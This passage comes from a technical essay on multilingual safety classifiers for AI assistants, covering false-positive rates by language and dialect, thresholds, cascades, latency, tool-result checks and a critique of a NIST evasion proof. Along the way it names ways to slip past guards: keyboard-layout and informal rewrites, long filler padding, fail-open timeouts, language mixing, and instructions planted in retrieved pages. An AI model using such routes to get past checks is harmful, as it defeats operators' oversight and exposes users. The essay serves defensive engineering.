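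Oblakov and colleagues report both false positives and false negatives in Russian. For harmless requests close to the boundary with harmful ones, their guard's false positive rate varied greatly by topic. It flagged 24.5% of requests related to weapons and 15.5% of those related to discrimination, but none related to drugs or self-harm. Each figure comes from only about 110 requests.

HaloGuard has a separate threshold for each label, which lets an operator be strict about weapons and lenient about topics that people often discuss legitimately. Setting these separately for each language would quickly become unmanageable, because HaloGuard's 46 policies and 47 languages would require 2,162 thresholds, most with far too few harmless prompts to calibrate them. It is more realistic to adjust thresholds by language first, and by category only where the flagged prompts show a clear problem.

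For errors caused by the form of the text, Oblakov and colleagues rewrote the same requests in eight ways:

| Form of the Russian request | FPR | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All lower case | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Symbols inserted | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Characters replaced by symbols | 12.7% | 12.2% |
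| Latin letters | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| Informal rewriting | 10.7% | 30.7% |

The wrong keyboard layout raised the FPR about fivefold, from 5.3% to 26.2%, on the roughly 450 harmless requests that the researchers rewrote. The 1.6% given earlier for clean text is too low a baseline for this comparison because it covers all 4,234 clean harmless requests, while the rewritten ones were on the same topics as harmful requests and harder to begin with. The counts imply an FPR of about 1.2% on the other 3,784 clean requests, so shared topics alone made false flags roughly four times as common.

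Some of these errors look easy to prevent. Converting prompts to lower case before scoring would make the versions in capitals and random capitals identical to the lower-case version, so their FPRs would fall from 17.3% and 19.3% to 3.3%. The guard would also miss fewer harmful requests. Text typed in the wrong keyboard layout is almost as easy to correct, because each key corresponds to a known letter, but the system first has to detect the wrong layout. The released guard does no such cleaning.

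Informal rewriting is harder to handle. It doubles the FPR, and the guard also misses almost a third of the harmful requests, so lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also add false flags. Retraining didn't solve the problem either. Over six rounds of new training data, higher recall on altered harmful requests repeatedly came with more false flags on altered harmless ones, or fewer false flags came with lower recall.

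### Dialects

Two people can write the same language and still get different treatment. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that read prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties. NSFW-T is an open classifier, and the last column is for OpenAI's moderation service:

| Variety of English | NSFW-T, FPR | NSFW-T, recall | OpenAI, recall |
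|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

For African American English, NSFW-T's FPR and recall rose by about the same amount, as if every score had moved up. A higher threshold would partly reverse this. For Chicano English, the FPR rose by 28 points and recall by less than 5, so no threshold would restore the original performance. NSFW-T did better on Jamaican English than on the standard variety, so departures from the standard don't always trigger more flags.

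OpenAI's service almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any variety (0.2% in standard English), but it caught fewer harmful ones in most dialects. The loss was larger in German, where recall fell from 31.9% in the standard language to 24.1% in Bavarian. Someone comparing only false positive rates would have missed these drops in recall.

Kim and colleagues also added random typos to the standard prompts until, as measured by an embedding model, they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The typos barely changed NSFW-T's FPR, so the classifier was reacting to the dialects themselves and not to unfamiliar text in general. The study's main weakness is that no native speaker checked the dialect prompts, which were written by a model and may exaggerate the dialects' distinctive features.

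Separate thresholds offer little help here. A language identifier normally returns "English" for all six varieties, and guessing a user's ethnic background from their spelling to choose a threshold would create a new problem. More varied training data is a better remedy. When Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier on standard English alone, its FPR in the dialects differed from its FPR in standard English by an average of 11.5 points. With 1% dialect text in the training data, the difference was about 0.1 points. Real traffic will probably need more than 1%, because the study's harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources and the retrained classifier could separate them almost perfectly.

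The labels used to measure FPR can also be biased. Sabadin and colleagues review research from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. If annotators wrongly mark harmless dialect text as harmful, flagging it counts as a correct detection, and the measured FPR is too low for the group whose text is wrongly flagged most often. So the people who label a test set should include speakers of the dialects in it.

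### Milder responses and appeals

An operator doesn't have to choose between blocking a prompt and answering it normally. With two thresholds, the system blocks prompts with the highest scores and does something milder with those in between, such as giving an answer from a less capable model or asking the user to reword the request. In the Turkish example, the operator could block at the threshold with an FPR of 1% and use the milder response down to the threshold with 85% recall:

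| Turkish prompts | Blocked | Milder response | Answered normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1% | 6% | 93% |
| Attacks | 56% | 29% | 15% |

Turkish speakers then face outright blocks no more often than English speakers, and the screen reacts to as many attacks as it does in English. This reduces the inequality but doesn't remove it, because 6% of harmless Turkish prompts get worse service. An operator should report the rates of both outright blocks and milder responses for each language, because the milder response can otherwise hide a poor classifier.

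Asking the user to reword a flagged prompt also invites an attacker to try again, so it suits an account's first flag better than its fifth. The request should be in the user's language, and it shouldn't tell people to stop mixing languages unless the mixing is what the classifier can't handle.

Milder responses don't correct a wrong verdict, so users also need a way to appeal. There seems to be little published evidence on appeals against input classifiers, but some problems are predictable. People who can't read the notice won't appeal, so few appeals in Amharic may only mean that the notice was in English. Attackers can appeal too, and an operator who automatically adds every disputed prompt to the harmless training data lets them shape the classifier. A person who reads the language should decide the appeal, without relying on a second score from the classifier that flagged the prompt.

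Review workload depends on the number of flags, and a language with few users can still produce many. At a false positive rate of 1%, 500,000 harmless English prompts produce 5,000 false flags, the same number as 100,000 harmless Turkish prompts at 5%. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* recommends setting the review budget for each language from the measured share of cases that need review. If that share is high, it recommends collecting more training data rather than lowering the standard.

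### Recalibrating on live traffic

A threshold that worked on test data can fail badly on other text. NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small*, an open classifier for prompt attacks in nine languages, comes with a threshold that kept the FPR at or below 1% on its developers' validation data. On five outside test sets with harmless prompts, the FPR was between 9.4% and 83.4%. It was 33.9% on one set made up entirely of harmless prompts that are hard to tell from attacks. NeuralTrust advises operators to reset the threshold on traffic like their own, but gives no error rates by language. Operators who fine-tune a classifier on their application's prompts, as Meta recommends, also have to reset the threshold afterwards, because fine-tuning changes the scores.

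Live traffic makes the FPR fairly cheap to monitor. When attacks are rare, nearly all flags are false and the share of prompts flagged is close to the FPR. In the opening example the classifier flags 1.08% of all prompts, and its FPR is 1%. If it flags 1% of English prompts and 5% of Turkish ones, either Turkish users send far more attacks or the Turkish FPR is too high. Reading a sample of the flagged prompts settles the question:

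FPR ≈ share of prompts flagged × share of those flags that are wrong

If the classifier flags 3% of Turkish prompts, and readers find that 180 of 200 randomly chosen flags are wrong, the FPR is about 2.7%, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. A random sample of 200 prompts from all Turkish traffic would include only about five false flags, too few for a useful estimate.

Missed attacks are much harder to find this way. In the opening example, 200 missed attacks are among about 989,000 unflagged prompts, so a reviewer would have to read almost 5,000 random prompts, on average, to find one. Reviewers can find more by reading prompts that scored just below the threshold, but they will still miss attacks that the classifier rated as clearly harmless. An operator therefore still needs a fixed set of test attacks in each language, and should rerun it whenever the threshold changes.

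Only prompts that a reader has confirmed as harmless should count towards a new threshold. Automatically resetting each threshold every week to flag the top 1% of traffic in that language would give attackers control of the threshold in languages with little traffic. If a service receives 10,000 Hausa prompts a week, someone who sends 100 obvious attacks fills the entire 1%. The threshold then rises to the level of those attacks, and the classifier no longer flags subtler ones.

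## Arranging the checks, their delay and their upkeep

Users wait for a screen on every message, including the harmless ones that make up nearly all the traffic. The delay has five parts, and language affects most of them:

| Part of the delay | Depends mainly on | Effect of language |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizing | Length of the text | Negligible |
| Translation, if the screen uses it | Number of tokens the translator writes | English skips this step |
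| Classifier passes | Number of tokens scored and length of the verdict | The same text takes more tokens in some languages |
| Queueing | How busy the hardware is | Long texts hold up the ones behind them |
| Waiting to show the first words | How much of the answer the output classifier must score first | A batch of tokens contains fewer words |

Translation can take longer than all the other input steps combined, because a translation model generates its output one token at a time. At 500 tokens per second, a 500-token translation takes one second, and the classifier can't start until the translation is done. A guard model that outputs a single token spends almost no time generating output.

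Holding back an answer until it is complete adds even more delay. If an assistant writes 100 tokens per second, the user waits six seconds for the first word of a 600-token answer. A streaming check on batches of 20 tokens would delay the first words by about 0.2 seconds.

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) report in *Persona Guardrail* that the ride-hailing company Uber limits its guard to a small, fixed fraction of the application's own processing time, or less than 100 ms for 90% of calls. Commercial models accessed through an external API couldn't meet this target consistently because of network and serving delays, so Uber runs an open Qwen3 model on its own servers. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

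The average or median delay is a poor measure of queueing. When Uber's engineers raised the load on one processor from 5 to 50 requests per second, the median stayed between 19 and 25 ms. The slowest 1% of calls took at least 77 ms at the lowest load and at least 104 ms at the highest. These timings exclude network and application delays. If slow calls occur independently, an exchange with an input check and an output check has about a 2% chance of including one.

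### Token cost by language and script

The token premium measures how much more text a model has to process in one language than in another. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, calculates it from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

premium = tokens for the text in this language / tokens for the same text in English

With a premium of 3, a 500-token English prompt becomes 1,500 tokens and needs three 512-token windows instead of one. The prompt needs five windows if each one starts halfway through the previous one.

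The premium depends on the tokenizer as much as on the language. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a premium for Bengali of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The assistant might therefore process a Bengali prompt as about 780 tokens, while a guard built on Qwen2.5 needs about 2,250. An operator therefore has to measure the premium with the classifier's own tokenizer.

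Yoruba had the highest token premium of the tested languages with GPT-4o's tokenizer even though it uses Latin letters, so a non-Latin script isn't the only cause. Many guards are built on Qwen 3 models. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that Qwen 3's tokenizer averages 2.93 tokens per word in Yoruba, 1.71 in French and 1.25 in English.

Among languages with few speakers, however, script makes a large difference to the number of tokens. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that those in Latin script need relatively few tokens, while those in other scripts need very many. Tamasheq, a Berber language, needs far fewer tokens in Latin letters than in its Tifinagh script. Restoring romanized prompts to their usual script may help a classifier recognise an attack, but it can therefore also make the check slower.

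A very low token count can mean that the tokenizer doesn't cover the script. Câmara warns that such a tokenizer may replace long stretches of text with a single "unknown" token. This may explain why, in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums*, the tokenizer of the multilingual encoder BERT used less than half as many tokens for Shan, a language of Myanmar, as for English. GPT-2's tokenizer used 19 times as many tokens for Shan as for English. A classifier that receives mostly unknown tokens is fast but can't detect anything, so an operator should count the unknown tokens for each language.

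Models may also make the most errors in the languages they process most slowly. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites research on 16 African languages in which models were less accurate where words took more tokens. A shortage of training text could cause both the higher token counts and the lower accuracy, so a better tokenizer alone might not improve accuracy.

### Delay and accuracy of published guards

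The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro published the broadest comparison of speed in September 2026. Oblakov and colleagues ran 15 guards on the same benchmarks and recorded the median delay. These are ten of them, with F1 scores multiplied by 100:

| Guard | Parameters | Median delay | English requests | Clean Russian requests | Altered Russian requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6B | 14.3 ms | 82 | 88 | 85 |
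| Shieldstral 1.0 | 3B | 14.7 ms | 85 | 72 | 82 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6B | 16.9 ms | 86 | 78 | 78 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 20.5 ms | 73 | 48 | 77 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6B | 37.2 ms | 85 | 63 | 81 |
| SingGuard | 2B | 53.4 ms | 84 | 87 | 84 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text | 15B | 63.2 ms | 82 | 77 | 73 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 8B | 71.8 ms | 85 | 81 | 86 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8B | 152.7 ms | 86 | 80 | 89 |
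| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 8B | 243.3 ms | 87 | 68 | 71 |

The fairest comparisons are between sizes of the same guard. The 8B Qwen3Guard takes four times as long as the 0.6B version. It scores only one point higher in English but 17 points higher on clean Russian requests, so an operator who tested only in English would see no reason to use the larger model. The two YuFeng models show a similar but smaller difference.

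A guard model's size alone doesn't determine its speed. The 15B OpenGuardrails model was faster than the 8B Qwen3Guard, perhaps partly because guards output verdicts of different lengths. HiveTraceGuard-Pro outputs a single token, while Qwen3Guard-Gen adds a category of harm to its verdict.

The ranking has several weaknesses. Oblakov and colleagues ran each guard once, in their own test software, and nobody else has reproduced the comparison. They wrote the Russian requests themselves and used them to make development decisions. Their guard caught 99.9% of a separate set of Russian prompt injections, but at least 27.1% of that set overlaps with the guard's training data. The test data behind the English column also overlaps with the training data of both HiveTraceGuard-Pro and Nemotron.

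The delays are also hard to transfer to another server. The same HiveTraceGuard-Pro weights had a median delay of 14.3 ms in one configuration and 32.75 ms in another, so a 0.4 ms lead over Shieldstral doesn't matter in practice. The software also sent one request at a time, so the figures don't include time spent queueing.

Meta reports a latency of 92.4 ms for the 86M Prompt Guard 2 and 19.3 ms for the 22M version, on an A100 graphics processor with 512 tokens of input. The table leaves out these figures because Meta used different software and a fixed input length. Including them would make the 86M encoder look six times slower than a 600M-parameter guard.

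Meta's figures are more useful for estimating how much delay extra windows add. If a processor scored three windows one after another, the 86M model would take about 277 ms and the 22M model about 58 ms. Scoring them in parallel, as Meta recommends, could keep the delay near that of one window, but it still takes three times as much computation, and a busy server may not have the capacity. The 22M model is faster but weaker than the 86M model outside English.

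Caching can remove much of a guard's work. At Uber, about 93% of the guard's input is instructions and policy that are the same for every request, so the server reuses its earlier computation for them and processes only the user's text anew. If that text takes three times as many tokens, the new part triples, but from a small base.

### Before the answer, beside it or in stages

An input classifier that runs before the assistant adds its whole delay to the user's wait. If the classifier takes 150 ms and the assistant needs 400 ms to produce its first word, the user waits 550 ms. If both start together and the application holds back the answer until the classifier finishes, the user waits only 400 ms, and the classifier could take up to 400 ms without lengthening the wait.

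Running the input classifier and the assistant at the same time has two drawbacks. The operator pays for the assistant's work on prompts that the classifier then blocks, and the assistant may act before the verdict arrives. The system can hold back a written answer until then, but not an email already sent or a file already deleted. For this reason, Pal and colleagues require a verdict before the agent starts. A compromise is to let the assistant begin writing but hold every tool call until the classifier has passed the prompt.

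A classifier on the assistant's activations can't be the first check, because the assistant has to process the prompt before those activations exist (*COGNIT-Guard*, 2026).

A cascade lowers the average delay by using a slow classifier only where a fast one has doubts. If a first classifier takes 15 ms on every prompt and passes 5% to a second that takes 150 ms, the average is

15 + 0.05 × 150 = 22.5 ms

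The average delay is 22.5 ms, but 95 of every 100 users wait 15 ms and the other five wait 165 ms. Those five may mostly write in languages that the first classifier handles poorly.

The more serious problem is recall. In a cascade where only the second classifier blocks, and everything the first one doesn't pass on goes through, the second never receives the attacks that the first one missed:

recall of the cascade = share of attacks passed on × share of those that the second classifier flags

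The result can't be higher than the first factor, however good the second classifier is. In this invented example, the second classifier flags 95% of the attacks that reach it in either language:

| Language and setting | Prompts passed on | Average delay | Attacks passed on | Recall of the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 22.5 ms | 98% | 93% |
| Amharic, same share passed on | 5% | 22.5 ms | 60% | 57% |
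| Amharic, lower first threshold | 30% | 60 ms | 90% | 86% |

Even a perfect second classifier would raise recall in the middle row only to 60%. The operator can lower the first threshold for Amharic, as in the last row, or skip the first classifier for languages in which it is weak. If such languages make up 3% of traffic, sending that traffic straight to the second classifier raises the average delay from 22.5 to 26.3 ms. Prompts whose language the system can't identify should also go straight to the second classifier, since an attacker could otherwise mix languages to have a prompt screened by the weaker first classifier.

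In their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. This classifier sent about 10% of traffic to a second one, which used about three times as much compute per exchange. The first classifier therefore accounted for 1 / (1 + 0.1 × 3), or 77%, of the total compute. Most further savings had to come from a first classifier that used less compute, and a probe later replaced it. An operator can set the threshold by the same rule, but has to apply it to attacks in each language.

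Some cascades let the early classifiers block prompts as well as pass them. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes one with three stages: a list of text patterns, a small classifier on a CPU, and a larger model on a GPU. A prompt moves to the next stage only if its score is within 0.15 of the decision boundary. Narrowing this band reduced calls to the larger model but caused more attacks to be missed.

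A band of doubt works only if the small classifier gives uncertain scores to texts it can't judge. With a boundary of 0.5, an Amharic attack that scores 0.1 passes without a second check. Text patterns are similarly limited, because a pattern for an English phrase won't match its Turkish translation.

The second classifier should also have different weaknesses from the first. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests running its 0.8B model on every request and its 4B model on uncertain cases. But the larger model also flags about half of harmless Thai prompts, so it would be unreliable for the smaller model's uncertain Thai cases.

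Operators should time the finished cascade instead of adding up the times of its models. *COGNIT-Guard* reports a computing time of 14.27 ms for its cascade, calculated offline, and an average of 41.63 ms on a live server. The two figures were obtained with different thresholds, so serving overhead may explain only part of the gap.

### Retrieved documents and tool results

Any text that an outsider can write and the assistant will process needs a check. In the hotel example, that includes the guest's Portuguese message, the travel agency's German email and any train connection the assistant looks up on the railway's website. The hotel's own English conditions carry less risk if only staff can edit them.

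A screen that checks only the user's message and the final answer doesn't cover the tool results and tool calls in between. Uber's guard has these two checks, and Pal and colleagues state that they didn't test instructions planted in documents. The output check might still block a bad answer, but it can't restore a booking that the assistant has already cancelled. For an assistant with tools, the operator should check each tool result before it enters the context and each risky tool call before it runs.

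There is little evidence on how well classifiers find planted instructions outside English. *MIPIAD* (2026), a detector for instructions hidden in documents, emails, tables, web pages and code, calls the multilingual case underexplored and covers only English and Bangla. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) is a much broader benchmark of web pages, but most of it is in English:

| Language | Pages | Planted instructions | Planted instructions in the test part |
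|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29,999 | 34,457 | 8,350 |
| Spanish | 2,338 | 1,475 | 314 |
| Portuguese | 1,674 | 670 | 147 |
| German | 653 | 350 | 92 |
| Arabic | 430 | 68 | 16 |
| Bengali | 39 | 0 | 0 |

Finding all 16 Arabic instructions would show only that a classifier's recall in Arabic is probably above 83% (0.83^16 is about 0.05). The benchmark can measure false alarms in Bengali but not recall. English has more planted instructions than pages, so many of the non-English pages presumably contain an instruction in English. A detector that looks mainly for English commands could do well on those pages and still miss a German command on a German page.

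Retrieved text also multiplies the number of checks. If the assistant retrieves ten passages and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, up to 10% of harmless requests will include a flagged passage. Leaving out the flagged passage and answering from the others is usually better than refusing the request, because the user didn't write the passage.

The operator can avoid most of the added delay for stored documents by checking each one when it enters the collection. The system then keeps the verdict until the document or the classifier changes. Emails, web pages and other live results still need a check at the time of the request.

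### Timeouts and very long texts

A check will eventually fail to return a result in time. Oblakov and colleagues distinguish fail-open systems, which let all traffic through during an outage, from fail-closed systems, which block it. If 1% of calls exceed the time limit, a fail-open system lets 10,000 of a million prompts through unchecked. At the same timeout rate, a fail-closed system with a 1% false-positive rate would refuse about twice as many harmless prompts as it would without timeouts.

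Checks also take longer in some languages because the same text needs more tokens. A text that needs three times as many is more likely to reach the time limit. If the system fails open, letting prompts through when a check times out, attackers can get past the check by using such a language or padding their prompts. If it fails closed and blocks those prompts, people who write in that language get more refusals. The time limit should therefore leave room for long prompts in the supported language that needs the most tokens, and the operator should count timeouts by language.

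An application rarely needs a single rule for what to do when a check fails. When the main classifier times out, the system can try a smaller local one or let the assistant answer without access to tools. The system should hold or block requests that could cause serious harm, such as a payment or a question about dangerous chemicals.

An application that looks only for a flag can also treat text as harmless when the filter has returned an error instead of a verdict. Microsoft advises developers who use its content filter to check that the result contains no error.

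Very long texts need their own rule. Uber rejects any prompt over its length limit before it reaches the model, which affects 2.1% of its traffic and keeps the other requests fast. However, a token limit is stricter for some languages. With Qwen 3's tokenizer, 1,000 tokens hold about 800 English words but only about 340 Yoruba words.

Even if a guard accepts very long inputs, it may miss a short attack inside one. In one trial by Oblakov and colleagues, their guard labelled a harmful request safe when it came with about 80,000 tokens of filler. Their guard's input starts with the policy and ends with the message to be judged, so an application that has to shorten the input should remove earlier conversation from the middle.

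### Logging, testing and updating

Pal and colleagues log every decision with the policy version, the delay and the final outcome. For a multilingual screen, the log should also include the identified language and script, the number of tokens, any translation or timeout, and the cascade stage that produced the verdict. "Mixed" and "uncertain" should be separate language labels, because assigning each prompt a single language would hide the groups with the most errors.

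Most of this monitoring doesn't require the text of the prompts. Uber leaves the text out of its routine measurements and keeps only a sample for debugging. It removes or reduces sensitive content in the sample, limits access to it and deletes it after a set time. The sample may contain too few prompts in a language with few users, so the operator may need to sample a larger share of prompts in that language.

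Pal and colleagues stress that block rates and disagreements between two versions of a guard only show which cases to examine. A person who reads the language still has to decide which verdicts were wrong.

Every update should pass a regression test, which repeats old tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything. At Uber, a new policy has to pass on three test collections: clear-cut cases, attacks and difficult cases, and real traffic. It then runs in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic but its verdicts have no effect. A limited release follows, and the engineers can restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

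For a multilingual screen, these tests need a minimum result for each language. Suppose 90% of the test prompts are in English and 2% are in Swahili. An update that raises recall by one point in English and lowers it by 20 in Swahili improves the average by half a point, so it would pass a test that checks only the average.

Changes to other parts of the system should trigger the tests too. Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of 1Password, recommends automatically running a fixed set of attacks whenever a model is updated, instructions change or an agent is reconfigured, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. Switching to a new assistant should also trigger the tests, since it may understand romanized attacks that the old one couldn't.

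When a new attack appears, the operator can respond in this order:

1. Add the attack's embedding to a codebook, if the screen has one, and recheck the codebook's threshold.
2. Write versions of the attack in the other supported languages, in romanized form and in common mixtures, and have native speakers check a sample.
3. Write a harmless counterpart for each version.
4. Put all versions of some attacks in the training data and all versions of others in the test set.
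5. Retrain the classifier, reset its thresholds and run the regression tests.

Step 4 keeps all variants of an item in the same data split. Pal and colleagues likewise keep all variants from one attack campaign together. They also limit how many examples may come from one source, which makes it harder for a single attacker to steer the next version.

### Vassilev's argument that every guardrail can be evaded

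In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that these checks will always need upkeep. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* claims that some prompt can defeat any finite set of guardrails. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics.

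Vassilev assumes that a policy blocks some prompts and allows the rest, and that everything an AI system does is computation on strings of text. A "checker" accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. In the main version, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited. The argument has four steps:

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that is still forbidden.
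2. For any number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Now write a program that searches all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker verifies the statement. This program needs only some fixed instructions and the number n. If n is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits.
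4. If the search ever succeeded, a program much shorter than n would output a prompt that supposedly no such program can output. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, even where it is true.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow from the four steps. The statement that the checker can't verify concerns the length of programs that output a prompt, and a classifier doesn't need to know that length to flag the prompt. By the paper's own definition, the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. A screen that refuses everything is also a finite guardrail, and no prompt gets past it. A proof of the broader claim would at least have to require that the guardrail let harmless prompts through.

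A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. In one of its two cases, the theorem holds only because the statement about program length is false and a checker never verifies a false statement. We learn nothing about attacks from that case either.

Experience supports the practical conclusion better than the proof does. Attackers found serious jailbreaks in each of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Experts working outside the reward programme also used considerable effort and automated tools to find "universal" jailbreaks for the first cascade, which work on most of the test questions in one field. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, and that adding newly found attacks to a policy may make the attackers' task harder.

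NIST recommends constant searches for new attacks, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack require more resources than attackers have. Cunningham and colleagues give a rough idea of the effort involved. Attackers needed 27 hours on average to find a jailbreak that got the older system to answer every test question, and 100 hours to find the only one they found in its successor.

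An attacker can get past a multilingual screen using whichever language takes the least effort. If an attack takes 100 hours to find in English and five in Amharic, another month spent on English attacks won't make the attacker's work any harder. The testers should spend that month on Amharic, with people who speak it. Limits on what the assistant may do depend less on language. If the hotel's system requires a guest to confirm every cancellation on a separate page, a planted instruction can't cancel a booking on its own, whatever language it is in.
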